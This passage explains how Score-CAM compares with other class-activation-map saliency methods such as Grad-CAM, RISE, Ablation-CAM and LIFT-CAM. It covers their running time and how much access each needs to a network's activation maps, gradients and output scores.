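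Score-CAM's running time keeps it out of the largest research comparisons, though a few seconds hardly matter to someone who wants to understand one photograph. Cai left out gradient-free methods because of their running times, and Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues limited their main comparison to methods that need about as much computation as Grad-CAM. Many recent gradient-based methods therefore have no published comparison with Score-CAM on the same images.

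### Access to the network

*IS-CAM* (2020) notes that Score-CAM needs only the activation maps and the output scores. It therefore requires less access to the model than Grad-CAM, but it is not a black-box method. RISE would work with a service that returns only class scores, but Score-CAM would not, because it also needs the activation maps.

Ablation-CAM requires more access than Score-CAM because the user must be able to change the activation maps and run the head on the result, whereas for Score-CAM the user only has to read the maps. LIFT-CAM needs a backward pass with modified rules for the ReLUs, and ShapleyCAM needs second derivatives.

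Someone who can read the activation maps usually has the whole model and can also compute gradients. This isn't possible if the model was exported to a format that supports only forward passes, or if part of the network has no useful derivative, such as a decision tree in the head. Score-CAM is practical in these cases. But if the head is just average pooling and one linear layer, the original CAM needs only the activation maps and the learned weights, without a backward pass or masked images.
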